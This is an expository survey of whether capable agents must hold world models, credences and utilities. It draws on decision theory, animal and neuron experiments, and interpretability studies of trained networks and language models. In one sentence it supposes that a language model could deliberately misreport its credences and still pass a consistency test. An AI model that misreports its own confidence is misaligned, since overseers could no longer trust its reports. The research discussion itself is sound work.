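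An agent can know the probability of every outcome of each action and still be unable to answer some causal questions. After a muddy trip by the short path, the courier may not be able to tell whether the long path would have kept its wheels clean on that occasion. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even if an observer recovers the transition probabilities exactly, they don't in general determine the answers to such questions.

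### Agents that fail at some goals

The main theorem assumes that an agent stays within a maximum failure rate on every relevant goal. But real agents often do well at most tasks of a given length and fail completely at a few. Richens and colleagues tested experimentally whether their method still works for such agents.

They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount of experience, they trained ten agents on different data and then used a simplified version of their method to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. These were the average errors:

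| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every level of experience, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the more experienced agents. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely improved accuracy, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

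However, the agents in the experiment were designed to learn a world model and plan with it, although the recovery method had access only to their choices. The results therefore show that an observer can recover a model from a policy, but they aren't evidence that agents built without an explicit model develop one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption itself. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal, and prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it exceeds that rate. This counts against the idea that an imperfect agent could keep the same failure rate as its tasks grew longer without limit, at least if it has no memory of what it has already done. The result doesn't contradict the original theorem,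 which sets a maximum depth and whose proof uses only a small family of goals.

Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A delivery may depend on getting through one locked gate, and a courier can succeed while being completely wrong about a woodland path that it never uses. If the agent has a failure rate of δ, below 0.5, on goals that depend only on the chance P of getting through the gate, the error in the recovered value of P is at most

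1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06 at n = 20. It never falls below 0.026, because the second part doesn't depend on n. The procedure also requires the engineer to supply the true probability, so that it can check the agent's choices against that value. The engineer can therefore use it to certify what an agent knows about a transition the engineer already understands, but not to learn about the world from the agent.

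### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because a courier that knows nothing about the path can choose its door by tossing a coin. It then commits to each result half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever k is. The best possible courier succeeds with probability at most 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never more than one half.

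The same paper extends the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in. Suppose the courier is blind. It can still wander at random until it has taken the short path ten times, and each of those trips has a 0.7 chance of being clean. The only choice that matters is which door to leave by, and the courier must have information about the 0.7 to choose correctly, even though it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

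As Cifuentes acknowledges, this works because the goals concern the true state of the world. If they concerned only what the courier observes, a blind courier could be optimal and know nothing about the park. The result might also fail if the courier were penalised for being slow, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead recover predictions about observations. They assume that the environment restarts from time to time, so that an observer can put the agent back in the same situation and test it again.

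Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The either-or goal about ten trips is a list of 1,024 alternatives, one for each order of clean and muddy trips. A goal with only two alternatives could ask the courier either to leave by the front door and make three clean trips in a row, or to leave by the back door and make one muddy trip. If the chance of a clean trip is 0.7, these alternatives succeed with probability 0.343 and 0.3, so the courier should use the front door. If the front door requires four clean trips in a row, its chance of success drops to 0.24, and the courier should switch to the back door. Together, these two choices put the probability of a clean trip between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the ten-trip goals gave.

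### Average regret and the need for memory

Nayebi replaces the limit on an agent's worst failures with a limit on its average regret over a range of tests. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen if the agent carries out certain actions. If the better side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret as a fraction of the best possible result is

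4mw / (1 + 2m)

A mistake adds a lot of regret when m is large and little when the odds are nearly even. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right, though it can get many of the close ones wrong. Good results are informative only if the right answers vary. If nearly every trip in the tests ended with clean wheels, a courier that always bet on clean wheels would do well without knowing anything, much like the courier that never touched its heater.

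In Nayebi's framework, an agent that can't see everything needs memory. Suppose the courier stands at the gate under a grey sky. The short path is muddy with probability 0.75 after a wet night and 0.25 after a dry one, but the view from the gate is the same. A courier that has forgotten which kind of night it was has to bet the same way in both cases. If it bets on mud, it does as well as possible after a wet night. After a dry night, it wins with probability 0.25 when it could have won with probability 0.75, so its regret is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3. Its average regret over the two cases is 1/3. Betting on clean wheels, or tossing a coin, gives the same average.

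The memory theorem generalises this example. Here the odds are at least 0.25 from even, in opposite directions, so the margin is 0.25. If the courier's memory confuses such cases in 30 per cent of the tests, its average regret must be at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, however it bets. So if we measure an average regret below 0.1, we know that its memory confuses such cases in less than 30 per cent of the tests.

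To avoid this regret, the courier only needs to remember one bit, whether the night was wet. It doesn't need a credence of 0.75. Nayebi proves that even-odds bets can't reveal the size of a probability in general, because a courier that puts the chance of mud at 0.7 places the same bets as one that puts it at 0.9, no matter how many such bets on mud an observer offers them.

Bets with several thresholds solve this problem, in much the same way as Savage's tickets. Suppose the owner has each courier choose between the bet on mud and each of ten lotteries, whose chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The first courier prefers the bet to seven of the lotteries and the second prefers it to nine, so the owner estimates their probabilities of mud as 0.7 and 0.9.

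With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the average squared error of these estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15. With a single lottery at even odds, the limit is 0.5 even for an agent with no regret, because the observer learns only whether the probability is above or below one half.

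Nayebi also gives conditions under which two capable agents must have matching memories. Both must have vanishingly small regret on the same tests, and neither memory may contain distinctions that the tests don't require. The tests must also include a clear enough bet to separate every pair of situations that call for different confident answers. The agents' memory states then match one to one "up to invertible recoding", which means that either agent's memory can be converted into the other's without losing information. Theagents may still use different codes, so one courier might record a wet night as a 1 and another as the word "mud".

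This shows less convergence between capable minds than it may seem to. A courier that also remembered the day of the week would perform just as well, but its memory would differ from that of a courier that didn't. The agents sort situations in the same way, into those where the answer is confidently yes, confidently no, or neither, but they needn't share any numbers, let alone a format.

### What a recoverable model isn't

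Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model. It doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or that it knows its environment in any deeper sense. For example, the courier with two doors can answer the owner's questions about ten trips with only a ten-entry list that gives the back door for every k up to 6 and the front door from 7 onwards. The owner can work out from the list that a clean trip has a probability of about 0.7. But no entry contains that number, and the courier couldn't use the list to decide whether to cover the parcel.

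So the theorem doesn't refute Brooks if he meant only that an agent can do without explicit representations. The list is the kind of direct policy that an engineer could install or training could produce. The theorem rules out a general agent whose policy carries no information about how the world works. If training produced the policy, it also had to supply that information, so Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

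Lists soon become impractical, though, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, by Cifuentes's calculation. A machine of limited size would need something more compact to handle a large share of them, and a stored model is an obvious candidate. This argument makes an explicit model likely, but it relies on a premise about storage that isn't part of the theorem. Wentworth's version includes such a premise, so it supports more conclusions about what is in the agent's memory.

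Whether the encoded model amounts to belief depends on the account of belief. The courier's answers may be enough on a functional account based only on choices, but Fodor's account and causal-role functionalism also set conditions on its internal states. No result about policies alone can show that an agent meets those conditions, but an engineer can check by examining its internal states.

### The difference from Savage's theorem

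Savage's theorem derives probabilities from coherent preferences, but those probabilities may be very inaccurate. A courier who expects snow in July can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent performs well, and the probabilities they recover are close to the true ones. They don't assume that the agent's preferences are coherent, and they need to know only what it does, whereas Savage needs a ranking of every act, including those the agent would never choose.

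Despite these advantages, the method recovers probabilities that describe the environment and needn't match the agent's credences. A courier might have a credence of 0.4 that any given trip will be clean when the true chance is 0.7. It might also value success 1.75 times as much for each clean trip along the way and half as much for each muddy one. These multipliers, which made the state-dependent courier choose like the original one, have the same effect here, so this courier always picks the right door. The method therefore returns the true chance of 0.7, as the theorem guarantees, even though the courier's credence is 0.4.

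Richens and colleagues describe a variant that does recover the agent's own model. It assumes that the agent has a model and does nearly as well as possible according to that model, even if the model is wrong. A courier that wrongly put the chance of a clean trip at 0.5 would switch doors at 5, and the method would return about 0.5. The variant is less demanding than Savage's theorem because it allows for imperfect planning. But it assumes rather than shows that the agent has a model, and it also assumes that the agent cares only about the probability of success, which excludes the courier with the odd utilities. Anyone who wanted to use it to show that agents have credences would still need a premise like the Reality Condition.

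### Is there a similar result for utilities?

In all these theorems, someone outside the agent supplies the goals. The owner tells the courier what counts as success, and the observer knows what the owner said. The results therefore can't show that an agent must have utilities of its own.

Richens and colleagues relate their theorem to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning finds a policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from the policy and the environment, and their method finds the environment from the policy and the goal. They note that a single policy doesn't fully determine the goal, so an observer has to know what the agent would do in several environments.

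Suppose an observer moves the courier between parks with different chances of rain, and the courier knows these chances accurately. It takes the short path whenever the chance of rain is below 0.4 and the long path whenever it is above. If the short path is worth 10 when dry and 0 when wet, the long path must be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The observer can therefore infer the courier's utilities by changing the odds, just as changing the goals revealed its probabilities. But this inference assumes that the courier maximises expected utility. Without some such assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and every reward function fits the policy.

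A selection theorem for utilities would have to show that an agent can't perform well without them, and the memory argument shows part of this. If the owner tells a courier only once, at dawn, whether to hurry or to keep its wheels clean, a courier that forgets the order will act the same way in both cases and do badly in one of them. To do well in both, it must keep some record of its goal. This record would play part of the role of a desire, since it affects what the courier does and persists while evidence about the weather changes. But each goal can only be achieved or missed, so these goals give the courier no reason to represent how much better one outcome is than another.

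Nayebi suggests that agents facing a mixture of conditions need persistent internal variables that resemble "functional primitives of emotion". Under the theorem behind this suggestion, an agent's memory must register a change of conditions when the change reverses which bet is likely to win. For example, a courier might need to register that the rainy season has begun. Even if this memory resembles a mood, it holds information about the world that would be just as useful to a courier with quite different desires.

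The closest counterpart for utilities is Robson's result that all rules for choosing between gambles that are optimal whatever the odds have the same implicit utility function. Robson varies the odds and holds fixed what counts as success, while Richens and colleagues do the reverse. In both cases, whatever is held fixed can be recovered from the agent's choices.

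## What has been found inside brains and trained networks that choose well?

A policy that encodes accurate probabilities may be just a list, so researchers have to examine an agent's machinery to learn whether it has credences or utilities. Suppose an engineer finds a voltage inside the courier that rises and falls with the chance of rain. The engineer can decode the chance of rain from the voltage, but the courier might not use it. If changing the voltage changes the courier's path, the courier does use it. Even then, the voltage could be a humidity reading or a direct command to take the long path. To fill the role of a credence, the voltage must respond to many kinds of evidence about rain, guide choices besides the choice of path, and combine with whatever the courier wants at the time.

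### Rats and devalued food

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether an animal's action depends on a stored value of its outcome. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Later, in sessions without the lever, they made some rats ill after eating the lever's pellets and others ill after eating the free ones, so that each group came to reject that kind. They then brought back the lever but delivered no more pellets. The rats that had learned to reject the lever's pellets pressed less than the others.

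To behave this way, the rats must have used both a record of which food the lever produced and that food's current value. A stored score for pressing, like the 7 the courier gave the short path, would not have been enough, because such a score falls only after presses with poor results, and in the test both groups' presses went equally unrewarded.

In a further experiment in 1982, Adams found that the result depends on how much training the rats get. After 100 rewarded presses, they pressed less when the food lost its value, but after 500 they kept pressing for pellets they would no longer eat. An observer who saw only the training sessions could not have told which mechanism was controlling the pressing.

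These experiments show that an animal's information about what food is worth can change separately from its information about how to get the food, which is part of the role of a desire. They are much weaker evidence that the animal stores degrees of value, since a mark for "good" or "bad" could produce the same result. They also didn't vary how likely a press was to bring food, so they aren't evidence of a stored probability.

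### Value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for utilities more directly in 2006. They let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts while recording single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes. They inferred how much a monkey valued each juice from its choices. For example, if it chose one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape was worth three drops of apple to it.

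*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons identified in experiments like this. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the offered juices, chosen value cells follow the value of the juice the monkey picks, and chosen juice cells signal which juice that is.

Offer value cells have no fixed scale. A cell's firing rate rises linearly with value, but more steeply when the available values cover a smaller range. Suppose a cell adds 2 spikes per second for each unit of value when offers run from 0 to 10. If offers run only from 0 to 5, it adds 4 per unit, so an offer worth 5 produces 20 extra spikes per second instead of 10. Changing the range didn't affect preferences, although shrinking it for grape alone would have made grape more attractive if the brain simply compared the firing rates of grape cells and apple cells. Some other part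 of the decision circuit must therefore correct for the change in scale. A firing rate represents a value only in relation to the rest of the circuit, much as a utility of 6 has meaning only in relation to the utilities of other outcomes.

A utility also has to include everything that matters to the choice. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* describes experiments that varied the effort needed to get a juice. Offer value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex combined this effort with the other attributes of the offer. Researchers found no such cells in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, although neurons there encoded the value of the chosen option. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) also studied monkeys in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showing them two options one after the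 other. When the second option appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between the two.

These recordings show that researchers can decode values from the orbitofrontal cortex. Other researchers have silenced the area to test whether animals use it to choose, with conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the middle part in rats and found no effect on choices between goods. The same treatment did disrupt a task in which rats had to work harder and harder for each reward, so the inactivation was working. The team had already found that silencing the outer part didn't affect choices either.

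*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite. Silencing the lateral orbital area made the mice choose less consistently and made the relative values of the juices shift erratically. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) also reported that rats needed activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and in a connected part of the striatum, to make economic decisions. These studies used different species, tasks and parts of the cortex, so their results don't strictly contradict one another.

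Even the positive results don't show that animals use offer value cells in particular, because silencing an area affects every kind of cell in it. It is also unclear whether these cells track an option's utility alone or its utility multiplied by a probability, the only kind of quantity the product courier stored. If a monkey is sure to get the juice it picks, the two are equal, so an experimenter would have to vary the probability of getting the juice to tell which one a cell tracks.

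### How neurons might carry a probability

One proposal, called a probabilistic population code, is that groups of neurons encode probabilities in their spike counts. Suppose the courier has "wet" cells, which average 4 spikes when rain is coming and 2 when it isn't, and "dry" cells, which do the reverse. If the spikes occur randomly and independently, each extra spike from the wet cells doubles the odds of rain, and each extra spike from the dry cells halves them. Five wet spikes and three dry ones therefore multiply the odds by 4, which raises a credence of 0.3 to about 0.63, as dark clouds did. The brain could combine this evidence with independent evidence from another sense just by adding up the spikes.

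A rival proposal is that neurons draw samples, as in Icard's account of credence. If the brain's credence in a wet afternoon were 0.63, the pattern of activity for a wet afternoon would appear 63 per cent of the time. An experimenter who recorded for long enough could decode the same probability from either kind of brain. The activity might also represent something other than a probability, as in the example of image contrast.

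Philosophers disagree about whether brains need to contain states that represent probabilities. Bayesian models, which combine prior probabilities with evidence, predict many features of human perception. Instrumentalists regard these models as useful summaries of what people perceive. Michael Rescorla, a realist, argues that a successful model is evidence that the perceptual system has states that roughly match the model's probabilities and change roughly as the model describes. His view doesn't specify the format of these states, so it is equally compatible with population codes and sampling.

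Rescorla's case draws partly on experiments that change people's prior assumptions. People normally interpret shading as if light came from above. After training in which touch revealed that the light came from a different angle, they judged the shapes of shaded objects differently, and the change carried over to another kind of judgement. A realist can explain this by saying both judgements use one stored prior. An instrumentalist can adjust the model for each task, but cannot explain why the same adjustment works for both. However, a stored best guess about the light's direction would carry over just as well, so the transfer is better evidence for a stored assumption than for a stored probability.

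### Networks trained on games of chance

Trained networks are easier to study than brains, since researchers can read and change every number in them. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from each step to the next, on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In the simplest gambling task, each game gave the network 20 turns on two slot machines, whose chances of paying out changed between games. The best possible player updates its beliefs by the laws of probability, and it needs to remember only how many times each machine has paid out and how many times it hasn't.

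The trained networks played almost exactly as well as the ideal player. To compare their memories, Mikulik and colleagues trained a separate network to translate a recurrent network's memory into the ideal player's. When the ideal player acted on the translated memory, its outputs closely matched the recurrent network's. The networks had therefore kept the information that ideal play requires.

Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. An ideal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, while a trained network may also store the order. The networks played well without having minimal memories, which is why Wentworth's theorem had to assume minimal memory. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*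 (2025) reports that networks with an added prediction module come closer to the ideal states in a gambling task.

In the gambling tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often translate an untrained network's memory into the ideal player's states about as accurately as a trained network's. A large network with random connections tends to turn each history of wins and losses into a different state, so a translator can recover that history even though the network has learned nothing. Accurate decoding alone therefore does not show that a network has beliefs about the machines.

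The trained networks' memories respond to evidence as credences should, and the networks play well because of these memories. But a win was always worth the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks could combine the same information with new utilities.

### Belief states in transformers

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, a kind of network that processes a sequence of tokens in layers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether small transformers trained to predict the next token keep track of the hidden process that generates their data.

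One example is a process that endlessly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Suppose an observer knows this rule but not where in the cycle the sequence begins. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit is 0 with probability 0.5, but the observer should have different expectations about the digits after it. The observer's probabilities for the positions in the cycle are called a belief state.

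Shai and colleagues trained transformers on more complicated processes with known belief states, then used linear regression to look for those states in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes as it handles an input. In one process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal when plotted on a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from a network with 64 activations per position. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the regression hadn't imposed the shape on the data.

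Another process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Differences between belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's internal states, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. The network kept information about the more distant future, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

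These regressions show that the belief states can be decoded. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence about how transformers compute them. A transformer handles many positions in parallel and moves information between them through components called attention heads, so it can't simply update one belief state token by token. Piotrowski and colleagues altered the equations for ideal prediction to allow for this, and the altered equations predicted in detail how the attention heads worked.

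*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) concerns processes with several independent parts. Five such parts with three states each have 243 combined states, but a network can store its beliefs about each part in a separate pair of dimensions, so it needs only ten dimensions. Independence gave Schwarz's robot the same saving, but here a network can learn it without a designer building it in.

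A language model can also form beliefs about statistical quantities in its prompt, such as the mean and spread of a set of numbers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that the model's internal states for different means and spreads lie on a curved surface. Moving the activations in a straight line can therefore have unintended effects, such as changing a second quantity along with the intended one. Interventions that follow the surface are better at changing only the intended belief. These interventions show that the states affect the model's predictions, which decoding alone would not show. But making a prediction isn't the same as choosing between more and less preferred outcomes, so these states have been shown to fill only the part of a credence's role that concerns evidence and prediction.

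### Plans in a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The network is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the game to plan with.

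Bush and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed a connected route from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as we would expect if the agent was using the time to search.

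To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added activations that stood for "never" to the squares on the short route, and activations for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they tried random activations of a similar size.

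| Layer of the network | Agent's route: plan edited | Agent's route: random change | Box's route: plan edited | Box's route: random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent uses the states that the probes decode. But these states represent what the agent will do, so they resemble intentions more than credences or utilities. Sokoban involves no chance, and an agent can solve it without using probabilities. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is also weaker than the evidence that it follows them, because the evidence for evaluation consists of examples in which the agent seems to drop a route that won't work.

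### Do language models have utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to their answers. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility and some random variation. If the averages of two outcomes differ by 1, and each outcome's utility varies with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 76 per cent of the time. The answers of more capable models fitted a single utility function more closely, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models become more capable.

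The fitted utilities represent choices numerically, so they don't settle what the models contain. Critics also question how far these utilities apply beyond the original questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model ranks countries differently depending on its deployment setting, and argues against treating such rankings as fixed properties of the model. A defender could reply that each setting creates a different agent with its own utilities, but then the fitted numbers don't describe the model as a whole.

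Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work for outcomes with higher fitted utility. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

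| Prompts compared | How often the first prompt produced the better piece |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to work hard against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The promised outcome made no detectable difference. An agent that valued both outcomes and had no reason to save effort would do its best for each, so it would show no difference either. But the models had not been doing their best, since the plea to work hard improved their results. They might also not have believed in the imaginary sponsor, although a harmful outcome did lower the quality of their work. The simplest reading is that the fitted utilities describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, but don't guide their other behaviour as desires would.

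*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave language models choices with uncertain outcomes and found that the preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than the models' own statements did.

Researchers have also asked models about other people's preferences. If someone would pay £10 for an umbrella and £4 for a hat, they should pay £6 to swap the hat for the umbrella. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that models' numerical judgements of this kind don't fit any single utility function. This is a problem for software that uses such judgements to act on a person's behalf, but it isn't direct evidence about the models' own preferences.

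Researchers have also looked for utilities inside language models, as a direction in the activations that separates good outcomes from bad. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) tests one such direction by keeping the outcome fixed while changing how the prompt encodes it and what happened earlier. If the direction represented only the outcome's utility, its reading should stay the same, but, as the title indicates, it sometimes changes.

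### When is an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a language model's internal state a belief. They focus on states that mark a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence.

- Accuracy: the state should be mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the model to be right.
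- Coherence: it should be consistent across logically related sentences and different wordings of the same claim.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should use the state to produce its output, in the way it would use a belief.

All four are matters of degree, and no single one is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an earlier test of a probe that was more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had detected some feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

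Two of the conditions, accuracy and uniformity, are chosen partly because they are useful to researchers. On Lewis's account, a believer with misleading evidence should have reasonable but false beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness is more attractive in theory. They require accuracy instead because it is easier to test and helps explain why a model performs well. Uniformity is also a practical requirement, since a model could track truth differently for each subject. A state that fails either condition could still be a belief on a functional account.

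The hardest condition to test is whether a network uses the information found in its activations. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how a model handles conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in plain text and another to answer in JSON, a data format. Adding the direction in the model's activations that best separated the two kinds of case raised the rate of the target behaviour only from 13 to 16 per cent. Adding a direction that separated them less well raised it to 53 per cent.

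Steering a model along a direction also doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction. An engineer can move the courier's wheels by attaching a battery to a wire that usually carries no current. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* therefore treats the effects of adding and removing a direction as separate questions.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model uses something closer to a credence. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was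 about 77 per cent.

For direct evidence, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations they could change. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones, then added the difference to its activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when they lowered its confidence and on 7.0 per cent when they raised it.

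This shows that the model uses the information, but it is less clear that the information is confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The difference in activations may therefore include a direct push towards or away from abstaining, like a voltage that makes the courier take the long path. A stronger test would check whether the same change also alters the bets the model accepts and the confidence it states.

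### Do stated probabilities explain choices?

The credence a language model states when asked may have little to do with what the model does. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model how likely it was to make certain choices, and the probabilities it stated differed from those implied by its actual choices.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's utilities. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 0.4 probability of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to have the disease more often than undiagnosed patients given the same probability, then its decisions reflect information that the stated 0.4 leaves out, so 0.4 isn't the credence behind them. Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the model's utilities don't depend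 on the details of each patient, since otherwise suitable utilities could explain any pattern of diagnoses.

All four models failed the test on all four medical tasks, though often by a small margin. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 per cent. For the weaker Llama 4 Scout, the reduction was 15 per cent. Passing would show only that a model was indistinguishable from an agent with the stated credences, and a model that deliberately misreported its credences might also pass.

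Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat any single answer as an imperfect sign of a hidden degree of belief. They asked nine models about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision. Smolin and Wilder inferred one number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

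Some of the decisions came in three versions that should lead to the same choice:

- act if the probability is above one third;
- act, given that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm;
- take a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

If a bet gains two points when it wins and loses one when it fails, an agent that maximises expected points should accept it only if its credence p in winning is above one third, because 2p − (1 − p) is positive only then. Weaker models changed their threshold with the wording, and often needed a higher probability before betting. The strongest models came close to the threshold they were given in every version.

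This is the best evidence so far that something in a language model fills the role of a credence, because the same number combines correctly with different payoffs. The method resembles Elliott's test for Robo, in which an observer keeps the beliefs fixed and varies the desires. But the evidence is behavioural, and a huge look-up table like Block's could produce the same answers.

The models' stated probabilities also provide evidence that preferences alone can't. For the best models, predictions from one stated probability were over 90 per cent as good as predictions from all the other answers together. A theorist could still describe such a model as having different credences and state-dependent utilities that exactly offset them, but would then have to explain why its stated probabilities match the odds at which it bets.

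Smolin and Wilder also examined what a model's credence depends on. They had two models write out several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. A model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, are the same each time. So if the model has a credence about a particular patient, it depends partly on the reasoning the model has just written, not on the weights alone.
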